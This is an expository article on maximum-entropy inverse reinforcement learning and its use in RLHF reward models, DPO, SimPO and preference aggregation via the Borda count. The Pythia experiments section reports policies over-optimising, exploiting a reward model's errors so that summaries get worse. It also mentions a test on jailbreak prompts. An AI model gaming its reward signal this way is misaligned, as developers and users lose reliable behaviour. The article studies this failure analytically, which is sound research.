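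Earlier models assigned probabilities to individual turns instead of whole routes. Suppose two roads lead to the destination, and one splits around a small park just before the end, making three equally good routes. A turn-by-turn model gives the undivided road 50% and the route along each side of the park 25%. Ziebart and colleagues object that such models can give equally good routes different probabilities, and that the best route may not be the most likely one. Their own model gives each of the three routes a probability of 1/3.

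But the model then predicts that two thirds of drivers take the road that splits. If drivers use both roads equally often, and some feature distinguishes the roads, the model can fit this only by giving the road that splits a penalty of log 2, about 0.69. Near-duplicate routes therefore distort the inferred reward, much as near-duplicate replies distorted the utility of B.

### The taxi experiments

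Ziebart and colleagues used GPS to record 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh for 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. The road network had more than 300,000 segments and 900,000 possible transitions between them. They divided the recordings into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested on the other 7,403.

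Each route had 22 features, which counted miles by road type, speed and number of lanes, and turns by kind. Given the start and destination, each model predicted a route. The researchers measured the share of the driver's actual route, by distance, that the prediction covered, and how often that share was at least 90%.

| Model | Average distance matched | Routes at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
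| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Turn by turn, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Turn by turn, lowest-cost route | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

The maximum-margin model uses the weights that make the demonstrated routes better than all alternatives by as much as possible. Maximum entropy scored highest on both measures, and the differences were statistically significant. Its lead over the fastest route is large enough to show that drivers care about more than time. Its lead over the turn-by-turn model is only about one percentage point in distance matched and two in routes matched, so most of the gain over the fastest route comes from learning weights at all.

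In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) added the time of day, the day of the week and live traffic reports to the features. They also gave each road segment its own feature, so that the model could learn that drivers avoid a particular street. The average distance matched rose to 82.6%, and 61.0% of routes were at least 90% matched. Some of the improvement may come from training on 80% of the routes instead of 20%. In a separate test that isolates the effect of context more cleanly, the model predicted 91.0% of individual turns correctly without the contextual features and 93.2% with them.

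Both experiments fitted one set of weights to the routes of all 25 drivers. The earlier paper calls the result the drivers' "collective utility function". The later one notes that the method could also learn separate weights for each driver. Its authors had good reason to expect differences between people, because when they asked 21 students to choose among seven routes between two familiar places, no route was the favourite of more than eight, whatever the time of day or the weather. Students may vary more than professional drivers, who know the alternatives better. But neither paper reports results for weights fitted driver by driver, so the accuracy figures don't show whether the drivers had the same preferences. A wrong prediction could come from a driver with unusual preferences, a missing feature or an error in the GPS data.

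### When actions have random results

A turn on a road network determines the next road, but in other settings the result of an action may depend on chance. Suppose a driver can take a ring road with a reward of 0.5 or a road with a drawbridge. The bridge is down half the time, for a reward of 2, and up the other half, for a reward of −2, so the expected reward of the bridge road is 0.

In their original paper, Ziebart and colleagues found the exact calculation for such cases intractable. They assumed that chance has only a limited effect on behaviour, and multiplied the weight of each trajectory by the probability of its chance events:

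P(τ) ≈ exp(θ·f(τ)) × (probability of the chance events in τ) / Z

The ring road then has a weight of e^0.5, or 1.65, and the bridge road 0.5e² + 0.5e^−2, or 3.76. The model therefore gives the bridge road a probability of 70%, although the ring road is better on average. It also implies that the bridge is down on 98% of the trips that use the bridge road, as if the driver could choose whether it is down.

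Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, removed this flaw by requiring that each action depend only on what the person has seen so far. The *causal entropy* of a policy adds up the entropy of each action given the states and actions up to that moment, and leaves the probabilities of chance events as they are. Maximising it under the same constraints on average features gives three equations:

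Q(s, a) = θ·f(s, a) + expected V(next state)

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summed over the actions a

P(a given s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and continuing from there, while V(s) is the value of being in state s. Replacing the log of the sum with a maximum would give the standard equations for optimal behaviour. The new model averages over chance outcomes before taking the exponential. In the example, Q is therefore 0 for the bridge road and 0.5 for the ring road, which gives the bridge road a probability of 38%.

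Because the model keeps the true probabilities of chance events, a policy that matches the demonstrator's average features in the model also matches them when someone carries it out. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey also extend a result by Grünwald and Dawid to show that the causal-entropy policy minimises the worst-case logarithmic loss for someone who predicts each action from the events so far. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes causal entropy as a remedy for one of the main theoretical drawbacks of the 2008 method.

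Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived the 2008 formula without the assumption about chance. They start from a distribution q that gives each trajectory the probability of its chance events, regardless of the reward. Among all distributions over trajectories whose average features match the demonstrations, they choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from q. The solution is q(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ), which is the 2008 formula. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, had already proposed maximising entropy relative to such a distribution, but did not derive the 2008 formula from it.

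The derivation shows which problem the formula solves exactly but does not change its predictions. The KL divergence penalises, but does not forbid, changing the odds that the drawbridge is down. In the example, the fitted distribution has an expected reward of 1.49 because under it the bridge is nearly always down, but a driver who took the bridge road 70% of the time would earn 0.15 on average. The feature-matching guarantee therefore holds for the fitted distribution but not for the policy extracted from it, so causal entropy is the better choice when outcomes depend on chance.

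Snoswell and colleagues also found that the published algorithms for the 2008 model only approximate the expected features, and Ziebart confirmed this to them. Their exact algorithm recovered rewards more accurately in their experiments.

### Rewards that explain the same behaviour

Maximum entropy selects a distribution over behaviour and returns a single set of reward weights. Arora and Doshi introduce this family of methods as a way to obtain "a distribution over potential reward functions", although their next subsection correctly describes a distribution over trajectories. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning does produce a distribution over rewards, by starting with a prior and updating it with each demonstration. That distribution shows how uncertain the learner still is about what the person wants. The spread of the maximum-entropy distribution reflects how variable the person's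 behaviour is, so it does not narrow as demonstrations accumulate.

Snoswell and colleagues write that their method finds unique reward parameters, which is true only if no feature is redundant. The taxi features in *Navigate Like a Cabbie* were redundant. In one example, a driver's route has 3.3 miles of highway, 2.0 of major streets and 0.3 of local streets, a total of 5.6. The miles in the four speed categories also add up to 5.6, because they describe the same roads. Adding ten to the weight of every road type and subtracting ten from the weight of every speed category therefore changes no route's total reward. An algorithm will still return one of these equivalent sets of weights, but which one depends on its starting point or on a penalty for large weights, not on the drivers' behaviour.

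Even without redundant features, moving reward from one part of a trajectory to another can leave behaviour unchanged. For example, adding 5 to the driver's reward for entering the motorway and subtracting 5 for leaving it keeps the total for each trip the same, so the driver behaves as before. In general, *reward shaping* assigns any number Φ(s) to each state s and adds Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step. Over a whole trip, the added terms sum to Φ(destination) − Φ(start), which is the same for every route. If later rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step, the added term becomes γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state).

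Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward that leads to a given policy when the person maximises reward plus entropy. For any value function V, exactly one reward produces both V and the observed policy. They make this plausible by counting unknowns. With n states and k actions in each, there are nk unknown rewards. The probabilities in each state sum to 1, so a fully known policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, and n remain free. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, where behaviour in a fixed environment again determines the reward only up to shaping and changes that affect only events of probability zero. Skalse and colleagues add that one can also shift reward between the possible results of an action without changing the policy, as long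 as the average reward stays the same.

These ambiguities don't affect predictions of the same behaviour in the same environment, but they can make predictions wrong after the environment changes. In the drawbridge example, a learner who sees only the driver's choices could assign a reward of 2 to the bridge being down and −2 to it being up, or 0 to both. With either assignment, the learner predicts that the driver takes the bridge road on 38% of trips. If a new timetable then keeps the bridge down 90% of the time, the learner predicts 75% using the rewards of 2 and −2, but still 38% using the rewards of 0.

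Watching the driver under both timetables would settle the question. The log-odds of taking the bridge road rise from −0.5 to 1.1 when the chance of finding the bridge down rises by 0.4, so the difference in reward between down and up must be 1.6/0.4, or 4. Cao and colleagues prove that observations in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determine the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives exact conditions under which two or three experts in different environments are enough, but the experts must have the same reward. If two drivers behave differently under different timetables, a learner who assumes a shared reward will attribute the whole difference to the timetable, even if only one of them dislikes bridges.

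All of these results also assume that the learner knows how the person turns rewards into actions. A driver who still takes the bridge road on only 38% of trips under the new timetable may dislike the bridge, or may wrongly believe that it is still up half the time. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that behaviour alone can never separate a person's reward from their rationality. The same policy could belong to someone who is perfectly rational for one reward, someone who always does the worst possible thing for the opposite reward, or someone who acts from fixed habit and whose reward could be anything. They also showed that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the implausible ones, because these can be about as simple as the plausible one.

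Maximum-entropy methods avoid the problem by assuming that people make mistakes at random and that worse mistakes are exponentially rarer. A learner that makes this assumption and uses the true timetable will wrongly infer that the driver with the outdated belief dislikes the bridge.

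## Where does maximum entropy enter the training of AI assistants?

Developers usually fit a reward model to comparisons and then train a policy against it, which *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) gives as the general formulation of RLHF. They rarely fit an assistant to whole trajectories, the approach Ziebart and his co-authors took with taxi routes. The exponential formula of maximum entropy appears in both the reward model, where it describes how a person chooses between replies, and policy training, where it describes how the assistant behaves.

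### Total wins and the Bradley–Terry model

Under the Bradley–Terry model, reply i beats reply j with probability p_ij = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_i − s_j)), where s_i and s_j are their scores. Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1928 to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than twenty ways of arriving at it. Henery derived it from maximum entropy in 1986, as did Joe in *Majorization, Entropy and Paired Comparisons* (1988).

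Suppose one user compares each pair of spreadsheet replies ten times over several weeks, with some inconsistency. A beats B 7 times, B beats C 9 times and A beats C 8 times, so A has 15 wins, B has 12 and C has 3. The derivation uses only these totals. It requires each reply's expected number of wins to equal its actual number:

w_i = Σ_j m_ij p_ij

Here w_i is the number of times reply i won, and m_ij is the number of times the user compared i with j. The table shows three sets of probabilities that satisfy these equations.

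| Outcome | Recorded frequencies | Another set with the same totals | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| B beats C | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| A beats C | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Entropy, summed over the pairs | 1.44 | 1.30 | 1.50 |

To find the set with the highest entropy, use Lagrange multipliers again, with one multiplier s_i for each reply:

−Σ m_ij [p_ij log p_ij + (1 − p_ij) log(1 − p_ij)] + Σ s_i (Σ_j m_ij p_ij − w_i)

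The first sum counts each pair once. Raising p_ij lowers p_ji by the same amount, so the derivative with respect to p_ij is zero when

−log p_ij + log(1 − p_ij) + s_i − s_j = 0

The log-odds that i beats j therefore equal s_i − s_j, which is the Bradley–Terry model. The scores are the Lagrange multipliers of the total-wins constraints, just as the taxi drivers' reward weights were the multipliers of the feature-average constraints. In the example, the scores are about 2 for A, 1.5 for B and 0 for C.

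Ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting gives the same scores, because the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to s_i is w_i − Σ_j m_ij p_ij, which is zero when the predicted number of wins equals the observed number. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the same fit in a third way, as minimising the KL divergence between the recorded answers and the model's predictions.

The fitted model predicts that A beats C more often than B does, although the record shows the opposite, because A has more wins in total and the model ignores which reply won against which. It also ignores who gave the answers, which matters when developers pool comparisons from different users. Aldous and Kolesnik (2018), in *To stay discovered*, prove that when every pair meets once, Bradley–Terry models can reproduce essentially any possible list of expected wins, with the most extreme lists reached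 only in the limit. Matching the totals is therefore no evidence that the model is right. To test the model, a developer has to compare its predictions with the record for individual pairs, such as A against C, where the predicted rate is 88% and the recorded rate is 80%.

The derivation also does not justify using total wins as the constraint. Hamilton and colleagues cite an argument from sports ranking that the results alone cannot imply that a team should have won more games than it did. They reply that this argument overlooks the bias of a finite record. They also mention that the psychologist Duncan Luce doubted whether entropy applied to choices at all.

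Maximum entropy leads to Bradley–Terry only under particular choices of the constraint and the measure of entropy. Joe shows that the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which assumes normally distributed noise in people's judgments, is also a maximum-entropy model. Aldous and Kolesnik keep the same total wins but replace p log p with another function, and get a model based on the Cauchy distribution. The two most common models, Bradley–Terry and Thurstone–Mosteller, usually give very similar fits, so the choice between them matters little.

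A reward model used in practice has weights on features, so its fitting equations match feature totals instead of win counts. If length is a feature and the winning replies contain 60,000 words in total, the winners' expected total under the fitted model must also be 60,000 words. In a neural network, the equations hold for the final layer's weights once training has converged. The maximum-entropy argument takes as given the features that the earlier layers compute.

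### When comparisons are sparse

Suppose the user has made only one comparison and picked A over B. A's observed total is one win out of one, but with finite scores its expected total is always less than one. Widening the gap between the scores always improves the fit, so the gap grows without limit. The probabilities do have a solution, because the constraint is satisfied only if A beats B with probability 1. Butler, in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, calls such estimates of 0 or 1 a drawback of the model. They are especially awkward for maximum entropy, which is supposed to assume as little as possible. The problem arises because the constraint treats a single observed win as if it were a known average.

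Lester Ford gave the general condition in 1957. The scores are finite only if, for every way of dividing the replies into two groups, each group contains a reply that has beaten one in the other group. A user who always ranks A over B over C violates this condition no matter how many answers they give, because A never loses.

A different problem arises when no user has compared replies in one group with replies in another. If users have compared A with B and C with a fourth reply, D, but never A or B with C or D, adding 5 to the scores of A and B changes no prediction about the pairs they compared. *Marginal minimization and sup-norm expansions in perturbed optimization* (2025) notes that each unconnected group needs an extra condition to fix the level of its scores. In RLHF, such gaps always exist between prompts and are harmless there, but a gap between groups of replies to the same prompt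 is not. Shared features can bridge that gap if the developer assumes that a feature is worth the same in both groups.

A penalty on large scores fixes both problems. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (2026) describes the standard version, the ridge penalty, which shrinks scores towards zero. If the developer subtracts (κ/2) Σ s_i² from the log-likelihood, the fitting equations become

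Σ_j m_ij p_ij = w_i − κ s_i

The predicted wins no longer have to match the observed wins exactly. After the single answer, the predicted chance that A beats B is 66% with κ = 1 and 89% with κ = 0.1. This difference comes entirely from the developer's choice of κ. For unconnected groups, the penalty sets the average score in each group to zero, which amounts to assuming that A and B are on average as good as C and D.

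Adding invented comparisons has a similar effect and makes the assumption easier to interpret. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) uses a prior equivalent to giving every item one invented win and one invented loss against an average opponent. With this prior, one real win over B gives A a 74% chance of beating B, and ten wins in a row give it a 94% chance.

### From rewards to a policy

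In the second stage, the developer has a reward model and wants a policy. For one prompt, let r(y) be the reward of reply y, π(y) its probability under the new policy, and π_ref(y) its probability under the starting, or reference, policy. The quantity to maximise is again the expected reward minus τ times the KL divergence:

Σ π(y) r(y) − τ Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Most papers write β for the weight τ. Now define

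π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ)

Taking the logarithm of this definition gives r(y) = τ log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + τ log Z. Substituting it for r(y) turns the objective into

τ log Z − τ × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero if π equals π* and positive otherwise, so the best policy is π*. Among all policies with the same expected reward, it is also the closest to the starting policy in KL divergence. This is the minimum cross-entropy method that Abbas used for utilities, with the starting policy as the target. Kim's answers fixed the constraints on her utility, but feedback does not determine what expected reward the policy should reach. The developer determines that by setting τ. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first project to apply RLHF to language models adjusted the weight during training to keep the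 KL divergence near a chosen target, while the current open-instruct code fixes the weight at 0.05.

If the starting policy gives each of N possible replies a probability of 1/N, the KL divergence is log N − H(π), where H(π) is the entropy of the policy. The objective then becomes

expected reward + τ × H(π) − τ log N

The last term is a constant, so a KL penalty with a uniform reference is equivalent to an entropy bonus. The best policy gives each reply y a probability proportional to exp(r(y)/τ), the same formula as for the commuter's routes. The table shows the results of both versions for the three replies, using the rewards fitted above and a starting policy that tends to write tutorials.

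| Reply | Reward | Starting policy | KL penalty, τ = 1 | KL penalty, τ = 0.5 | Entropy bonus, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| C | 0 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

With the KL penalty, B is still the most likely reply even though A has the higher reward, because the starting policy rarely produces A. This user would be better off without the starting policy's influence.

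The starting policy's influence is valuable for real text. If a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10^249 sequences of 53 tokens, nearly all of them nonsense. Suppose 10^20 of them are good summaries with equal rewards, and the rest share one lower reward. Under the best policy for an entropy bonus, good summaries would make up most of the output only if their reward exceeded that of the nonsense by more than 527τ. As with the near-duplicate replies, the result depends on how many items are on the list. The reference policy in RLHF gives nonsense almost no probability. Actual training also begins from that policy and stops long before the theoretical optimum, so the calculation shows only the direction in which the bonus pushes the policy.

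### Training without a separate reward model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two stages. It uses the same expression for the reward in terms of the best policy:

r(y) = τ log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + τ log Z

In the table, the KL penalty with τ = 1 makes A 2.75 times as likely as before and B 1.67 times. The logarithms of these ratios differ by 0.5, which is the gap between the two rewards. The term with Z is the same for every reply to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the difference between the two rewards. DPO can therefore adjust the policy directly until these log-ratios make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible.

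Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO), which Yu Meng and colleagues published in 2024, does not use a reference policy. Its reward is the average log-probability per token of a reply, multiplied by a constant, and it trains the model to give the preferred reply a reward higher than the other reply's by a fixed margin. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, derive SimPO from the entropy bonus in the same way that DPO is derived from the KL penalty. To get the average per token, they divide the weight of the bonus by the length of the reply. The terms with Z then cancel exactly only if both replies have the same length, and they add the margin separately. The entropy bonus therefore explains the general form of SimPO but not all of its details.

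### The Pythia experiments

DPO and SimPO usually learn from a fixed set of recorded comparisons. Çağatan and Akgün tested whether an entropy bonus could also replace the KL penalty in online training, where the model writes new replies and a reward model scores them. They used Pythia open language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The task was TL;DR, a standard test of summarising Reddit posts. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each summary was better than a reference summary, and a model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it won.

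Before reinforcement learning, the win rate was 30–35%. Good runs with a KL penalty raised it to about 50–55%. With an entropy bonus and the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, every run of the 1B model ended in *over-optimisation*, where the policy exploited the reward model's errors and its summaries got worse. At a tenth of that learning rate, the 1B model did reasonably well with the bonus, but it also reached about 50% without it, so the improvement can't be attributed to the bonus.

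At 2.8B, no run with an entropy bonus beat the starting model. Cutting the learning rate to a twentieth of the one that worked with the KL penalty didn't help, and neither did limiting the size of each policy update much more strictly. The written comparison of win rates concentrates on these two sizes, so the 6.9B runs add less evidence.

Çağatan and Akgün attribute the difference to what each term penalises. The KL penalty is large for summaries that the starting model would almost never write, and the reward model is also least reliable on these summaries. An entropy bonus does not protect against them in the same way, because an unusual summary that exploits the reward model counts towards entropy as much as any other.

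They also found that entropy rose in the over-optimised runs and fell in the good ones, and concluded that entropy makes over-optimisation worse. The correlation alone can't establish this, since a policy might become more random because it has drifted into strange text. A better test is to penalise entropy instead of rewarding it. At 1B, with a suitable weight, this prevented over-optimisation at the higher learning rate and gave win rates competitive with those from the KL penalty. At 2.8B, no weight they tried gave a stable improvement.

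The study ran each of its more than 40 configurations with one random seed, so it does not measure how much results would vary between repeated runs. One unlucky seed is unlikely to explain the repeated failures at 2.8B, but small differences between individual runs mean little. All the models are small by current standards, and the results come from one summarisation task and an AI judge.

The two penalties also differed in strength. The KL penalty had a weight of 0.05 on the log-probability of the whole summary. The largest entropy weight was 0.5 divided by the summary's length, or 0.01 for a summary of 50 tokens. Some of the difference in stability may therefore come from the entropy term's lower weight, although the argument about unusual summaries would still apply to a stronger bonus.

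SimPO worked better than the online entropy bonus, but on the 1B model it still over-optimised at every margin tested with a learning rate that suited DPO. It did well only at a lower rate. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that the fixed dataset and the margin partly substitute for a reference policy.

### Uncertainty about the user and randomness in the assistant

Luce extended the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to longer lists, where a user picks reply i with a probability proportional to e^s_i. For the three replies this gives 57%, 35% and 8%, the same figures as the entropy bonus with τ = 1. If a reward model predicts 8% for the tutorial, it predicts that this user would pick it about one time in twelve when shown all three replies. A policy with the same 8% answers about one request in twelve with the tutorial.

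The prediction is reasonable if the user sometimes misreads a reply or hesitates, but the assistant has no reason to copy these slips. If the fitted rewards are right, the random policy has an expected reward of 1.67, compared with 2 for always sending A. As with Abbas's utilities, uncertainty about the rewards doesn't change the best choice for a single request. A developer can therefore use maximum entropy to infer what a user wants and still build an assistant that answers the same request the same way every time.

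Keeping a policy random also helps during training, because the algorithm learns by comparing the scores of different replies. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, find that entropy helps an agent explore and makes it more robust, but can also make it fail at control tasks that need precise actions. Their experiments don't involve language models, though an assistant's reply sometimes needs to be precise too, such as a spreadsheet formula that must return the right date.

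## What does one reward model learn when many users' comparisons are pooled?

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to one user's comparisons reproduces the number of times each reply won. When a developer pools many users' comparisons, the model still reproduces these totals, but each total now combines the choices of people who may want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the fitted scores then rank the replies by the Borda count, an old voting rule. The Borda count is therefore the rule Rawat warned about, one that weighs people against each other without anyone having chosen it.

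Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects feedback but is not given to the model. Examples include the identity of the person answering, the day of the week, and the instructions a labeller was following.

### The Borda theorem

A reply's *Borda count* is its average rate of winning against the other replies. The theorem assumes that the developer shows every pair of replies equally often, has unlimited comparisons, and uses a model that can give each reply any score. The model's scores then rank the replies by Borda count.

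Siththaranjan and colleagues argue by contradiction, but there is a shorter proof. Let σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), and let s_i be the fitted score of reply i out of K replies. The total-wins equations require that

Σ σ(s_i − s_j) = (K − 1) × Borda count of i, summed over the other replies j

Now add an imaginary comparison of reply i with itself, which contributes 1/2 to each side. The left-hand side becomes G(s_i), where

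G(x) = Σ σ(x − s_j), summed over all K replies

G is the same increasing function of x for every reply, so a reply with a higher Borda count has a higher score, and vice versa. A ridge penalty adds a multiple of s_i to the left-hand side, which also rises with s_i, so the replies are still ranked by Borda count.

The proof uses only the total wins and the assumption that a larger lead in score means a higher chance of winning. Aldous and Kolesnik's Cauchy model, which matches the same totals but maximises a different entropy, would therefore rank the replies in the same order. The Borda ranking comes from matching pooled total wins, and the choice of entropy affects only the distances between the scores.

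### The three spreadsheet replies

Sixty percent of the spreadsheet users rank A over B over C, and the other 40% rank B over C over A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and with C, so its Borda count is 0.6. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and 100% with C, so its count is 0.7. C's count is 0.2. Solving the total-wins equations gives scores of about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C.

| Comparison | Share of users | Prediction of the fitted model |
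|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60% | 42% |
| A beats C | 60% | 78% |
| B beats C | 100% | 82% |

The model gets the direction of the first comparison wrong, and more data would not help, because the percentages are already exact. A is the first choice of 60% of users, which makes it the *Condorcet winner*, the reply that a majority prefers to each of the others. But a policy trained on these scores moves towards B. If the starting policy gives each reply the same probability and the KL penalty has a weight of 1, the best policy sends A 38% of the time, B 51% and C 11%. With a smaller penalty, it almost always sends B.

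*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) has an example with the same structure, in which five people rank colours. Three people rank blue first, but red wins seven comparisons in total and blue wins six. The paper calls this counterintuitive. A defender of the Borda count could answer that B is a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last, while 40% of users rank A last.

Abbas's maximum-entropy method gives the same numbers. Given only each group's ranking, it assigns A, B and C utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 for the larger group and 0, 1 and 0.5 for the smaller group. Averaged over all users, these are 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C, which are the Borda counts. Siththaranjan and colleagues do not discuss Abbas's method, but the agreement follows from the two definitions and holds in general. With K replies, a reply's equal-step utility is the number of replies ranked below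 it, divided by K − 1, which is also the share of its comparisons that it wins for that user. Pooling comparisons therefore ranks replies as if the developer had assumed equal steps for every user and weighted all users equally.

### Preferences of different strength

Users' true utilities can be far from equally spaced. Suppose the smaller group values B at 1, C at 0.9 and A at 0, and the larger group values A at 1 and C at 0. If the larger group values B at 0.1, the mean utility of A is 0.6 and that of B is 0.46. If it values B at 0.9, the mean utility of B rises to 0.94. The reply with the highest mean utility changes from A to B, but each group's ranking stays the same, so the comparisons do too. The pooled fit therefore ranks B first in both cases.

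No other method of analysing the comparisons could do better here. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the general point with an example of two replies. Everyone values the first at 0. In one population, half the users value the second at 3 and half at −1, so its mean value is 1. In another, half value it at 1 and half at −3, so its mean is −1. Users in both populations split 50–50 between the replies, so an algorithm given only their choices must give the same answer for both, and it cannot correctly identify the reply with the higher mean in each.

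They illustrate the harm this can cause with the example of an assistant that advises high school students on college admissions. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students in the United States. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so training makes the assistant mention the grant less. This slightly improves the replies for most users but badly hurts the students who need the grant to afford college.

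The paper gives no utilities for this case, but suppose that 80% of customers lose 0.01 from seeing the information and 20% gain 0.5. Showing the information raises mean utility by 0.092, but the reward model scores the reply without it higher by log 4, about 1.39. Switching to majority rule would not help the students who gain from the information, because the Borda count and a majority vote always agree when there are only two replies.

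The calculation also requires a common scale for different people's utilities, because the zero point and unit of each person's utility are arbitrary. If a developer set everyone's worst reply to 0 and best to 1, then with two replies, each reply's mean utility would equal the share of users who prefer it, and the low-income students would again lose. To say that the grant matters more to them, someone has to compare their stakes with those of the other users.

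Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled comparisons do rank replies by mean utility when users' deviations from the mean are independent across replies and follow the same distribution for every reply, under a mild condition on the distribution's shape. Independence fails for the spreadsheet users, because someone who dislikes A more than average also likes C more than average. The distributions differ when opinions divide sharply about one reply but not another. In one of the paper's counterexamples, 60% of users value the first reply at 10 and the rest value it at 0. The second reply is valued at 3 by 90% of users and at 1 by the rest, and everyone values the third at 2. The first reply has the highest mean utility and beats each of the others by majority, but the second has the highest Borda count.

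The authors tested the theorem on synthetic data with replies numbered from 0 to 1. Every user values a reply below 0.8 at its number. Above 0.8, half the users value a reply at twice its number and the other half value it at zero, so the mean utility still equals the number. The Borda count rises to 0.9 as the reply's number approaches 0.8, then drops to 0.45. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count and differed from the mean utility.

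Their second experiment used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which one set of comparisons favors helpful replies and another favors harmless ones. The prompts often revealed which standard applied, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite standard. They then tested reward models on 187 pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into doing something harmful. The model trained only on helpfulness preferred the harmful reply in 52.4% of pairs, the one trained only on harmlessness in 3.7%, and the one trained on both sets in 25.1%. Pooling produced a compromise between the two standards that nobody had specified. The experiment doesn't show that the Borda count describes this compromise, because the researchers did not compute it for these replies.

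### The loss of average utility

The examples of lost intensity assume that users always pick the reply they prefer. Random errors can help recover intensity, because people make fewer of them when they care more. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) analyses users whose choices each follow a Bradley–Terry model based on their own utilities, which lie between 0 and 1. The model multiplies differences in utility by a factor β that is the same for all users. At β = 4.6, a user picks their worst possible reply over their best possible one 1% of the time.

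The table applies this value to the two spreadsheet populations described above.

| Larger group's utility for B | Mean utility of A | Mean utility of B | A beats B, without errors | A beats B, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 60% | 59% |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 60% | 37% |

When users make errors, the populations give different answers, and the pooled fit picks the reply with the higher mean utility in both cases. But these errors help only partly. A user whose utilities for the two replies differ by 0.1 picks the better reply 61% of the time, and one whose utilities differ by 1 picks it 99% of the time. The second user cares ten times as much but moves the percentage only about 4.3 times as far from 50%.

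Gölz and colleagues measure the resulting loss using *distortion*, a concept they adapt from voting theory. Distortion is the highest average utility that any policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the trained policy, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 2 means that training can lose half of the achievable average utility.

They show that some loss is unavoidable with a population like the following. At β = 4.6, let 2.3% of users value one special reply at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 97.7% value the special reply at 0 and every other reply at 0.01. The few strong preferences and the many weak ones then balance, so that every comparison splits 50–50. The special reply has a mean utility of 0.0229 and each of the others has 0.0098. If each user answers only one comparison, no amount of data can reveal which reply is special. With a long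 list of replies, any method will usually miss it. In general, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is 2.34 for β = 4.6.

Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of the pooled fit without a KL penalty is strictly above the limit of 2.34 and at most the limit's square, about 5.5. They also prove that a different training method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the limit. As β grows, users become more consistent and the limit rises, until comparisons show only rankings. In classic voting theory, which assumes error-free rankings, the distortion of the Borda count is infinite.

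Actual losses may be much smaller than these worst cases. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, and measured utility with ratings held out from training. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 in the group of users it served worst. A policy that could take users' groups into account reduced this to 1.08. The test had only four options. Its simulated answers followed the Bradley–Terry model, so it gives no evidence about people whose errors take another form. Whitfill and Slocum's doubts about that assumption apply to all these guarantees.

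### The choice of replies to compare

Developers rarely show every pair of replies equally often. Suppose they draw the two replies in each comparison independently, but draw some replies more often than others. Gölz and colleagues observe that the fitted ranking still follows a Borda count, with each opponent weighted by how often it appears.

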